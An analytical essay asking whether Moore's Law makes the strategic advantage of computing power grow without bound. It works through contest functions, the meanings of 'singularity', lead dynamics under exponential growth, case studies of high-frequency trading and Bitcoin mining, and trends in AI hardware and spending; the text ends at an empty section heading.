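# Does Moore's Law make the strategic advantage of computing power grow without bound?

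## The claim and the premises it rests on

Computing power is useful in a contest. A side with faster machines can try more keys against an enemy's cipher in a day, or search further ahead in a game before making a move. Computing power has also grown exponentially for decades, following a trend called Moore's Law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The claim is a much larger conclusion drawn from these two facts, that the advantage computing power gives must also grow without limit and end in a technological singularity.

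Both facts are roughly right. But the step from "computers keep doubling" to "our advantage keeps doubling" requires several more premises, which people rarely state. Some of the words involved ("advantage", "lead", "singularity") also tend to change meaning during the argument.

### Moore's Law and compute

Moore's Law began as a remark about manufacturing cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components to put on one integrated circuit to make each component as cheap as possible. An integrated circuit is a single piece of silicon that carries transistors and other parts. Adding components spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past some point so many circuits are faulty that the cost per component rises again. The cheapest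 number of components was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for that rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He drew the trend line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

The forecast held up, and ten years later Moore examined what had caused the growth. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) credited larger chips with a factor of about 20 since 1959 and finer lines with a factor of about 32, which together make 640. The total increase had been about 65,000-fold, and he attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in the design of circuits and devices. He thought further cleverness could add only perhaps another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to something like a doubling every two years by the end of the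 decade. People now quote this slower version, which amounts to a factor of 32 in ten years and about a thousand in twenty.

The engineer Carver Mead named Moore's Law, which is not a law of nature. The industry came to treat it as a target, which the Computer History Museum calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore's two papers forecast the number of components per chip, not the speed of computers. But more transistors for the same money did mean more calculation for the same money, and many writers now use "Moore's Law" loosely for any exponential growth in computing power per dollar. Even in this loose sense, the trend describes what the whole industry can make, not how the computers are divided among rivals.

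"Compute" is the usual short word for computing power. It can mean either a rate, measured in operations per second, or the total number of operations a task takes. A machine that performs a trillion operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ operations in a day.

### What makes an advantage strategic

A strategic advantage is an improvement in what one side can expect to gain against an opponent who is also choosing its moves. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described this kind of situation, in which adversaries watch one another and each knows that the other is interpreting and anticipating his actions. A faster computer gives a weather service better forecasts but not a strategic advantage, because the weather does not react to them.

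"Expect" has its statistical meaning here, so an 80% chance at a prize worth 100 has an expected value of 80. The opponent can also choose to buy more computers. If it does, a purchase that would clearly have helped against a passive rival may not help at all.

### Gap, ratio and outcome

Suppose a leader has 4 units of compute and a follower has 1. The absolute gap (the leader's compute minus the follower's) is 3, and the compute ratio (the leader's divided by the follower's) is 4. The outcome is what the leader gets from the contest, such as its chance of winning. Much of the appeal of the argument from Moore's Law comes from treating these three quantities as the same.

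To get from compute to outcome one needs a rule. Economists use contest functions, which, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain, give each side's probability of winning from the effort that the sides put in. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of them. In the ratio form, with C₁ and C₂ for the two sides' resources, the first side's chance of winning is

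p₁ = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

where m fixes how sharply an imbalance tells. In the difference form it is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[k(C₂ − C₁)])

where k fixes how much one unit of difference counts. Now let both rivals' compute double every two years, and take m = 1 and k = 0.04.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Absolute gap | Compute ratio | Leader's chance, ratio form | Leader's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
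| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 128 | 32 | 96 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 4 | 0.80 | above 0.999 |

Under the ratio form, twenty years of Moore's Law multiply the absolute gap by about a thousand but do not change the leader's chance of winning. That chance also stays constant over time with a larger m. With m = 3, it is 0.985 both at the start and after twenty years.

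Under the difference form the growing gap does help, so the answer depends on which form applies. Hirshleifer thought that the ratio form suits battles under near-ideal conditions, with full information and an undifferentiated battlefield, and that the difference form suits wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. But he was writing about resources in general, and neither form automatically applies to compute. If the difference form did apply, a lead of 3,000 operations per second would matter as much between two modern phones as between two machines from 1950. That seems wrong for most uses of a computer, so the ratio form is the better first guess.

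In both forms, the chance of winning cannot exceed 1, so if the prize is fixed, there is a fixed limit to how much compute can add to the leader's expected gain.

### Two senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity, in the sense used here, when it becomes infinite at a finite time. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) illustrates this with two functions. The function 1/(1 − t) equals 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and it has no finite value at t = 1. The function 2ᵗ, which has the shape of Moore's Law, also eventually exceeds any limit, but it is finite at every finite t. At t = 100, for example, it is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Exponential growth is therefore unbounded but never reaches a singularity.

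Hardly anyone expects a physical quantity to become infinite. Ord (2026), who studies this kind of growth in AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on such models does, and assumes that something the model omits must take over before the date when it reaches infinity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) also says that the laws of physics will probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense. A well-known precedent comes from demography, where in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the 1/(1 − t) type to two thousand years of world population. The curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but a month before that date the population was still finite, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) noted.

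Walsh traces the loose sense of "singularity" to a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, in which John von Neumann spoke of technology accelerating towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which people's lives could no longer go on in their familiar form. Later writers tied the idea to machines more intelligent than people, and *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) reduces their usage to acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Here, the loose sense means machine-driven progress too fast for people to predict or steer. Such a singularity does not require anything to become infinite, and it could happen on a curve that later flattens out. This definition is vague, since "too fast" depends on who is doing the steering.

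### The argument in five premises

With the terms fixed, the argument looks like this:

1. The side with more compute than its rival wins contests.
2. Compute keeps growing exponentially.
3. That growth widens the lead that matters.
4. A wider lead keeps buying better outcomes.
5. The growing advantage feeds back into faster growth.

Different writers have put forward different parts of the argument. In support of premise 1, Hibbard proved in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that, in a game of prediction and evasion, a program with enough extra computing resources eventually beats its weaker rival every round. In *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks*, Benthall and Chuang (2018) coined the term "computational asymmetry" for a contest whose sides differ in computing power, even if they are otherwise alike. They built two games in which the stronger computer comes out ahead,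 though they could not show by how much. The inventor Ray Kurzweil combined premises 1 and 2 in *May the Smartest Machine Win* (1993), where he expected exponentially improving machine intelligence to replace geography, manpower and firepower as the basis of military strength.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* credits Premise 5 to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. If computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers, then each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the one before. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and infinitely many fit into four years.

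The conclusion that the advantage grows *without bound* depends on all four premises. If hardware stops improving, Moore's Law can no longer increase the advantage. If both sides' hardware improves at the same rate, premise 3 holds for the absolute gap in compute but fails for the ratio, as the table shows. Moore's Law by itself gives no reason why one side's compute should grow faster than the other's.

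Premise 4 is easy to accept in a form too weak for the job. Take the ratio form again with m = 1, and let the leader really pull away. Raising the ratio from 4 to 8 lifts its chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.89, and raising it to 16 gives 0.94. Each doubling of the lead helps, for ever, and all the doublings together can never add more than the 0.20 that was missing at the start. So a wider lead can keep buying better outcomes while the total stays bounded. To get an advantage with no bound, the prize has to grow as well, or the leader has to find ever more contests in which its lead counts. (One could measure the advantage in odds, which have no ceiling. But going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning multiplies the odds by about ten and adds less than one percentage point to what the leader can expect.)

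A *singularity* also requires premise 5. In the strict sense, it requires a strong version of that premise, in which the doublings shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Premise 5 is in tension with premise 2, because the feedback would end the constant doubling time. Predicting a strict singularity therefore means predicting that Moore's Law will fail because computing power will grow faster than the law allows.

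Premise 5 doesn't depend on a contest either. In Solomonoff's version, better computers speed up the making of better computers, whoever owns them. Two evenly matched powers could go through a singularity together with neither gaining on the other, and one power could pull steadily ahead without a singularity ever happening. The original claim treats the singularity and the widening lead as stages of a single process. They may be linked, since Ord points out that AI which speeds up AI research could widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. If he is right, premise 5 would supply the widening lead of premise 3, which ordinary hardware growth does not. But premise 3 would then rest on the feedback from AI research, and the argument would no longer depend on Moore's Law.

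Yudkowsky was sceptical about ordinary leads in computing, observing in 2008 that no country had ever turned one into the kind of supreme military advantage that the atomic bomb briefly gave the United States. Walsh, an AI researcher who expected machines to surpass human intelligence, doubted that they would go on to runaway self-improvement, arguing that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) examined each of Walsh's six arguments and reached similar conclusions, but gave more weight than he did to the chance of a singularity.

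## What exponential growth does to a lead

Premise 3 is that growth in computing power widens the lead that matters. That depends on how fast each side's compute grows and where the lead came from.

### Two rivals on the same curve

Suppose that compute doubles every d years for both sides, and that the follower runs L years behind, so that it has today what the leader had L years ago. If the follower starts with one unit, it has 2^(t/d) units after t years, while the leader has 2^((t+L)/d). Dividing the leader's compute by the follower's gives

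compute ratio = 2^(L/d)

in which t no longer appears, so the ratio stays the same for as long as the doubling goes on. Subtracting instead of dividing gives

absolute gap = 2^(t/d) × (2^(L/d) − 1)

which grows exponentially, at exactly the rate of compute itself.

By these formulas, if computing power doubles every two years, the rival that began with 1 unit is four years behind the one that began with 4, since a ratio of 4 equals 2^(4/2). After twenty years the gap has grown from 3 units to 3,072, but the follower is still four years behind.

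On a job of fixed size, the leader's head start shrinks as fast as the absolute gap in computing power grows. Suppose a job takes the follower 1,000 days at the start and the leader 250, so the leader has the answer 750 days early. After twenty years, both machines are 1,024 times faster and the gap has grown from 3 units to 3,072. The follower now needs about 23 hours and the leader about six, so the leader has the answer less than 18 hours early. A side that learns something two years before its rival can build a weapon or a factory around it, but it can do much less with 18 hours.

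Both sides may take on bigger jobs as their machines improve. If the jobs also grow 1,024-fold, the head start is 750 days again. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a study of how faster computing affects society, argues more generally that if everything sped up equally, there would be no change, because we notice speed only by comparing one thing with another.

Some things don't speed up, though, and they set fixed thresholds for computers to pass. For example, the decision to fire an airbag has to be made within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash. Dedicated electronics could do this by the early 1970s, and Sandberg notes that faster chips have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. When a contest depends on passing a threshold like this, the leader passes it L years before the follower and is the only one with the capability during that time. In the example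 of the two rivals, the leader would have this advantage for four years at every new threshold.

### Leads of time and leads of money

A ratio of 4 can arise because the follower is late, perhaps because it has to copy the leader's factories, or because it buys the same chips at the same time with a quarter of the money. While compute doubles every two years, nobody could tell these two followers apart by their compute alone. Their compute diverges when the pace of growth changes, as the formula L = d × log₂(ratio) shows. The table compares a follower who is always one year late with one who always has a quarter of the leader's budget.

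| Doubling time | Ratio, if the follower is one year late | Lag, if the follower has a quarter of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 | 4 years |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 years |
| 6 months | 4 | 1 year |
| Growth stops | 1, after a year | The follower never catches up |

Faster growth therefore raises the ratio against a late follower, but only once, when the pace changes. Against a poorer follower, it shortens the lag and leaves the ratio unchanged. The last row may be the most surprising. If Moore's Law ended, a lead that consisted only of being early would disappear, but a lead in money would last longer, because falling chip prices would no longer let the poorer side reach the level the richer side has already reached.

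Moore's Law in its loose sense concerns compute per dollar. A side's compute is its spending multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. If chip makers sell to everyone on the same terms, that number is the same for both sides, so the ratio of their compute equals the ratio of their budgets. A better chip sold to both sides gives each more compute but doesn't change the ratio. To change it, one side has to spend disproportionately more or get chips that the other can't.

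### How the ratio can grow

The ratio does grow if the two sides' compute doubles at different rates. If the leader's doubles every 18 months and the follower's every 24, the leader goes through four doublings in six years and the follower three, so the ratio doubles every six years. Starting from 4, it reaches about 40 after twenty years. The lag also grows, by four months every year, from 4 years to nearly 11. The lead widens exponentially and without limit, as the original argument requires, but only for as long as the difference in growth rates lasts. If the follower's compute instead doubles every 18 months and the leader's every 24, the follower draws level after twelve years.

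The most obvious source of a persistent difference is spending. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, found that the largest investors in AI were able to double their spending every two years on the compute used for training, which adjusts a model on large amounts of data. Smaller actors had little capacity to follow. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and its successor GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If a leader doubles its spending every two years while a rival's stays flat, the ratio of their compute also doubles every two years, even if chips never improve again.

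But budgets are limited. A programme whose cost starts at $100 million and doubles every two years would cost about $100 billion after twenty years and about $100 trillion after forty, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. Pilz and colleagues also expect that exponential growth in spending can last only for a limited time. Widening the ratio without limit by this route would need unlimited money, which Moore's Law doesn't provide.

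Denying the rival access to chips can also change the ratio. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, described a complex international semiconductor supply chain that governments regard as a matter of national security, which means trade policy can affect access to AI hardware. The effect depends on the kind of embargo. If the follower is frozen at today's chips while the leader's chips keep doubling in performance every two years, the ratio also doubles every two years. An embargo that holds the follower four years behind the best chips multiplies the ratio by 4, after which the ratio stays constant however long the embargo lasts. In both cases the embargo creates the lead, and the pace of Moore's Law determines how much each year of delay multiplies the ratio (by about 1.4 when the doubling time is two years).

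The ratio also grows if both sides follow the same curve and that curve is steeper than an exponential, as it might be if compute helped to produce more compute. The standard example is the function from mathematics that becomes infinite at a finite date T. Let the leader's compute be C = 1/(T − t) and let the follower have the same curve L years later. Then

compute ratio = (T − t + L) / (T − t)

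which has no limit as t approaches T. With L equal to one year, it looks like this:

| Years left before T | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |

A one-year lag hardly matters ten years before T, but five weeks before T it leaves the follower with an eleventh of the leader's compute. In this case, a small, constant head start does grow into an overwhelming ratio, even though both sides follow the same curve, so anyone who expects a singularity in the strict sense has a real argument for premise 3.

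The argument's weak point is its assumption of a constant lag. The follower must stay a full year behind while the leader's compute grows tenfold in under a year, and must neither buy nor copy what the leader has. The growth must also end eventually, as it does for any physical quantity. If it stops at 10 units, the leader reaches that level five weeks before T and stays there, the follower reaches it a year later, and the ratio of their compute falls from 11 back to 1. Such a lead is temporary, and it is worth a lot only if the leader can do something decisive before it ends.

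(On curves shallower than an exponential, the ratio between a leader and a late follower shrinks. If compute grew by one unit a year, a follower one year late would have half the leader's compute in the leader's second year and 95% in its twentieth. The exponential is the borderline case, in which a fixed delay keeps a fixed ratio.)

### A race for speed in the stock market

High-frequency trading is a good test of this result because firms have spent heavily on speed for years, and the opportunities they compete for are not worth more when someone reacts faster.

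A typical opportunity involves two products that track the S&P 500, an index of American companies. One is a futures contract traded in Chicago, and the other is a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges. When the price of the futures contract jumps, the fund's price should follow, but for a moment someone is still offering to sell the fund's shares at the old price. The first firm to reach the exchange takes that offer and keeps the difference. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it.

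Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, examined this pair of products with exchange data recorded to the millisecond. At that scale, the correlation between the two prices breaks down completely, which creates the opportunities. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Firms had to be faster to win it, but its profitability did not change. This 14-fold fall means the duration halved about every 19 months, which is close to the pace of Moore's Law, though faster cables and better locations contributed as well as faster computers.

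Budish and colleagues' model explains why. An exchange processes orders one at a time, so even if N firms see the same news at the same instant and respond with identical equipment, one order comes first and takes the profit. Each firm can therefore expect 1/N of it. If they all double their speed, each can still expect only 1/N of the profit, but has also paid for the new equipment.

That evidence covers one pair of products, which the same researchers thought was worth about $75 million a year. Measuring the whole business is harder because ordinary market data leave out the failed orders of traders who lose a race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used every message that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other about the shares of 350 large British companies, including the messages telling traders they were too late.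 There were about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. In their main analysis, a race required at least two participants to act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same moment, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing.

They found 537 races a day for the average company among the 100 largest, or about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winning trade showed a loss one second later. Extrapolating to share markets worldwide, they estimated that the races were worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages had to be to count as a race.

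Daily profits from races rose and fell with the volume of shares traded, and adding price volatility improved the fit slightly. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, Aquilina and colleagues put the total at $7 billion. Nine weeks of data can't show that profits stay flat while speeds rise, so the evidence for that still comes from the one pair of products followed from 2005 to 2011. But the London figures are also consistent with the idea that the market determines how much profit is available and speed determines who gets it.

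A speed advantage is still worth something to the firm that has it. Six firms won 82% of the London races, but they also suffered 87% of the losses, so even the fastest were mostly beating one another. Sandberg points out that when the fastest takes nearly everything, it can be rational to spend more on speed than would otherwise be efficient, to push slower competitors out. A firm that didn't keep up with exponential progress would soon lose its share.

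Speeding up every firm equally may even weaken a lead. If every firm becomes ten times faster, a winning margin of 5 microseconds shrinks to half a microsecond. The exchange's own systems add a little random delay, which let the message that arrived slightly later win about 4% of the races in London. Unless the exchange improves too, smaller margins should make this more common.

Fast firms do gain on people who don't get faster. The six leading firms took about 80% of the offers taken in races but supplied only about 42% of them, so much of the money passed from slower participants to faster ones. Two rivals whose compute ratio never changes can both pull away from someone who doesn't use computers. This is another case of unequal growth rates, with the slower rate at zero.

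The value of speed also depends on the rules. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them in an auction every tenth of a second, instead of one by one. A lead of 5 microseconds would then matter only when news broke in the last 5 microseconds before an auction, about one time in 20,000. The faster firm would keep the same computers and the same compute ratio but lose most of its advantage.

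### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is designed so that a miner's expected income depends on their share of the total compute. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a common record of payments, and miners compete to add the next batch of payments, called a block, to that record. A miner's computer repeatedly runs the block's data through a scrambling function, changing one number each time, until the output falls below a target. Every attempt has the same tiny chance of success, so a miner who makes 10% of all the attempts finds about 10% of the blocks. This is the ratio form of the contest function with m = 1, extended to many players.

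Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of mining so that faster machines don't find blocks faster and earn everyone more. Every 2,016 blocks, it measures how long they took and resets the difficulty so that, at the current level of compute, a block should appear every ten minutes on average. That makes 144 blocks a day, whatever machines the miners use.

A miner with 10 units of compute out of 100 finds 14.4 blocks a day. If everyone's compute doubles, blocks appear every five minutes for about a week and the miner finds twice as many, until the software doubles the difficulty and the miner is back at 14.4. If only this miner doubles its compute, it has 20 units out of 110 and settles at about 26 blocks a day. If everyone else doubles theirs and this miner doesn't, it has 10 units out of 190 and finds fewer than 8. A miner who gets a better chip before the others earns more until they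 have it too.

The reward doesn't grow with compute either. The winner of each block receives newly created coins and the fees that users pay, and the number of new coins halves roughly every four years. It was 50 per block in 2009 and has been 3.125 since 2024. When the coins rise in price, miners buy more machines, but the extra machines don't create extra coins. The most feared advantage in mining is control of more than half the compute, which would let a miner rewrite recent payments. That also depends on the miner's share, which stays the same if all miners grow at the same rate.

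### When growth brings new capabilities

Traders and cryptocurrency miners compete for a prize that more compute doesn't enlarge. In AI, more compute can produce a system that can do something new, so growth can change what is at stake even if the ratio between competitors' compute stays the same.

Pilz and colleagues use a curve that shows how well an AI model performs for a given amount of money spent on training. Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms provide more performance per operation, so the whole curve shifts over time. This shift has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, for the largest investors as well as for everyone else.

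The access effect can be fast. Training a program to recognise 93% of the pictures in a standard test collection cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. Better chips alone would have halved it about every two years, and better algorithms account for most of the difference. At the combined rate, an actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level in about three and a half years, compared with more than thirteen from better chips alone. But if both budgets stay the same, the leader still has 100 times as much compute by then.

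So a capability can spread while the leader stays ahead. If a capability appears once a model performs well enough, the leader gets it first and has a monopoly for a time. Later a company with a moderate budget can train such a model, and eventually an individual can, but by then the leader has moved on to something else. At this stage, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms. They present their curves as conceptual and make no claim about the slopes, so the curves show who is ahead but not by how much.

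The performance effect matters more while better performance keeps making possible new things that people want. It also matters more where participants compete directly, as in trading or a lawsuit, because being slightly better than an opponent can bring most of the reward. The access effect matters more once performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, better chips and algorithms could do almost nothing for the leaders, but they kept making the same accuracy cheaper for everyone else. The leader may still have a hundred times the compute, but it gains almost no advantage from it on that task. A model that keeps improving can also reach a practical ceiling. For example, a voice control that has to recognise a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rare words.

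Real competitors do not share every improvement equally. OpenAI published the architecture and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, and large firms such as Google and Amazon design some of their own chips. Both practices favour the leaders by keeping part of the improvement private. But followers can sometimes skip training altogether. When Meta released the trained parameters of Llama 2 in 2023, others could run the model without the compute needed to train it, and a thief who copied a secret model could do the same.

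The access effect can also hurt a leader who is still far ahead, because some capabilities are dangerous at a fixed level, however capable the best model is by then. Pilz and colleagues give the example of toxic agents designed with the help of a protein-predicting model. Even a much more capable model may not easily find a cure for them. In such cases, the leader can keep the same compute ratio over the follower and still become less safe with every doubling, since the harm depends on the follower's absolute capability.

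## How long hardware can keep improving

Premise 2 is that compute keeps growing exponentially. In the examples so far, both rivals went through ten doublings in twenty years, which is about how fast chips improved for decades. The compute used for AI has lately grown much faster, but most of that growth comes from buying more chips. Better chips and bigger purchases run into different limits, and the limits on purchases are closer.

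### What smaller transistors used to bring

Until the mid-2000s, making transistors smaller also made them faster, and a chip with more of them used no more power. Robert Dennard of IBM described why in 1974, and engineers call the effect Dennard scaling. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) works through one generation of chips. Each transistor becomes 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide, so it takes up half the area. The voltage also falls to 0.7 of its old value, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant. Signals have a shorter distance to cover, so the chip can run at about 1.4 times the old frequency. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

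C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the frequency. The capacitance also falls to 0.7, so the power is multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about one half. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, each using half the power, and the chip gets no hotter.

Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, explains how the law came to describe speed. Under Pollack's rule, a processor's performance rises with the square root of the number of transistors in its design, so doubling the transistors multiplies performance by about 1.41. Each new generation's higher clock frequency contributed another factor of 1.4, so programs ran about twice as fast without being rewritten.

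As transistors shrank, the voltage needed to switch them on and the current that leaks through them when they are off did not shrink with them. Together these set a minimum on the power each transistor needs, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains, so packing transistors more tightly began to produce more heat per square millimetre. In 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor that would have needed awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). Clock speeds have stayed near 4 gigahertz since. If they had kept rising by 40% every two years, they would now be around 160 gigahertz.

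Chipmakers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip and keeping some of the transistors switched off at any moment. More cores help only with work that can be split into parts that run at the same time. Training an AI model splits well because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Long calculations in which each step needs the previous result can't be split, and for these, hardware has improved far more slowly since 2005 than Moore's Law suggests.

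### Density and cost today

Transistors kept getting denser after 2005, but the pace has slowed. Zhang put the doubling time at more than three years in 2022. The industry's roadmap from the same year projects that the distance between neighbouring transistor gates will shrink from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037 (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). If transistors shrink by the same proportion in the other direction, density will rise by a factor of 1.6 in fifteen years, compared with about 180 under Moore's Law.

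Ho and colleagues consider the roadmap pessimistic. They take 2.5 nanometres, about five times the repeating unit of a silicon crystal, as the smallest spacing that might be possible. Reaching it would allow about 8.5 more doublings of density. Stacking transistors in layers could add to this if the heat from the inner layers can escape.

Chipmakers disagree on whether this is the end of Moore's Law. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considered it dead, while Pat Gelsinger, who then ran Intel, took the opposite view. Part of the dispute is about how to define the law. Friedman and Hanbicki (2021) argue in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* that the number of transistors on a chip cannot keep doubling in the same way, and complain that people stretch the definition until the law appears to hold.

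Moore originally wrote about the cost of each component, and the recent record on cost is less clear. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) reported that chips still offered more transistors per dollar every 18 to 24 months. But chipmaking tools double in cost about every four years, and each gain in density has taken more research effort than the last. So a denser chip no longer necessarily has cheaper transistors.

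Computing power per dollar is better documented, at least for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles about every 1.7 years, slightly faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's Law.

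Twelve quarters is a short record, however, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate the market. The figures also use the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real programs may not reach. A longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times higher, which is just over five doublings in nine years.

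Moore's Law in the strict sense has slowed well below its old pace, but the loose version, compute per dollar, is roughly on schedule for AI chips. Smaller transistors explain only part of the growth in compute per dollar. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the improvement of AI chips to higher transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI.

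### Better chips, more chips and better algorithms

The compute used to train leading language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar has therefore grown about 1.43-fold a year, almost exactly the 1.41-fold annual growth that doubles a quantity every two years. Training compute has risen about 10,000-fold over the period. If both rates held throughout, spending rose about 1,300-fold and compute per dollar about 8-fold.

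Epoch AI's sales figures show much the same split. Spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The compute sold in a quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, and about three-quarters of that growth, counted in doublings, came from spending.

Leading AI supercomputers have improved through both more chips and better ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips in them and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The growth in performance per chip overstates the progress of chips in general, because the leading machines use the best chips available, which cost more. The hardware cost of a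 leading machine rose 1.9-fold a year. The duration of companies' largest training runs also grew 1.4-fold a year, which increased the compute used without requiring more chips.

Better algorithms get more out of the same compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and economic forces all contributed. Dividing by 1.49 a year for hardware leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 for algorithms and economic forces together. The same calculation for the earlier example of image recognition gives a factor of about 2.8 a year for algorithms. Algorithms have therefore probably contributed more than chips to what a dollar buys in AI.

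| What grows | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a leading language model | 5 | 5 months |
| Cost of training one | 3.5 | 7 months |
| Results per dollar, from algorithms and economic forces | 3.4 to 6.7 | 4 to 7 months |
| Compute of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Number of chips in a leading AI supercomputer | 1.6 | 18 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 21 months |
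| Moore's Law, for comparison | 1.41 | 24 months |

Even if all the progress in compute per dollar is due to Moore's Law, it accounts for only about a fifth of the doublings in training compute. Most of the increase came from larger budgets, so the growth of AI doesn't show that Moore's Law is accelerating.

### Why spending runs out first

A chip that is twice as good can do twice the work in the same building, possibly on the same power. A second chip of the old kind also doubles the work, but someone has to manufacture it, pay for it and supply it with electricity. If computing power grows exponentially because people buy more chips, the resources used therefore grow at the same rate.

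Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030. The leading AI supercomputer would then contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They thought the money and chips would probably be available. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of a year's production, depending on how fast manufacturing grows. Power looked harder to secure, because no existing industrial site used that much and new supply needs permits and scarce equipment. Companies might have to spread a training run over several sites.

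Growth has kept up so far. The extrapolation for June 2026 was a machine equal to 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and using 600 megawatts. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and says that the largest centres are approaching a gigawatt. (The two counts of H100-equivalents may not use the same number format, so the comparison is rough.)

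The same trends can't continue for another generation. The power needs of the leading machine have doubled every year. If that continued after 2030, one machine would need all the electricity the world now generates, about 3,500 gigawatts on average, by 2039. If its cost kept growing 1.9-fold a year, it would equal the world's present annual economic output by about 2040. Spreading the machine over many sites helps with local power supply but doesn't change these totals.

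Once the power supply stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips become more energy-efficient. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that efficiency doubles about every two years. Pilz and colleagues found that the efficiency of whole supercomputers improves by 34% a year. So once spending stops growing, compute growth should slow to about the pace of Moore's Law, and how long it can continue depends on physics.

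### The minimum energy of a computation

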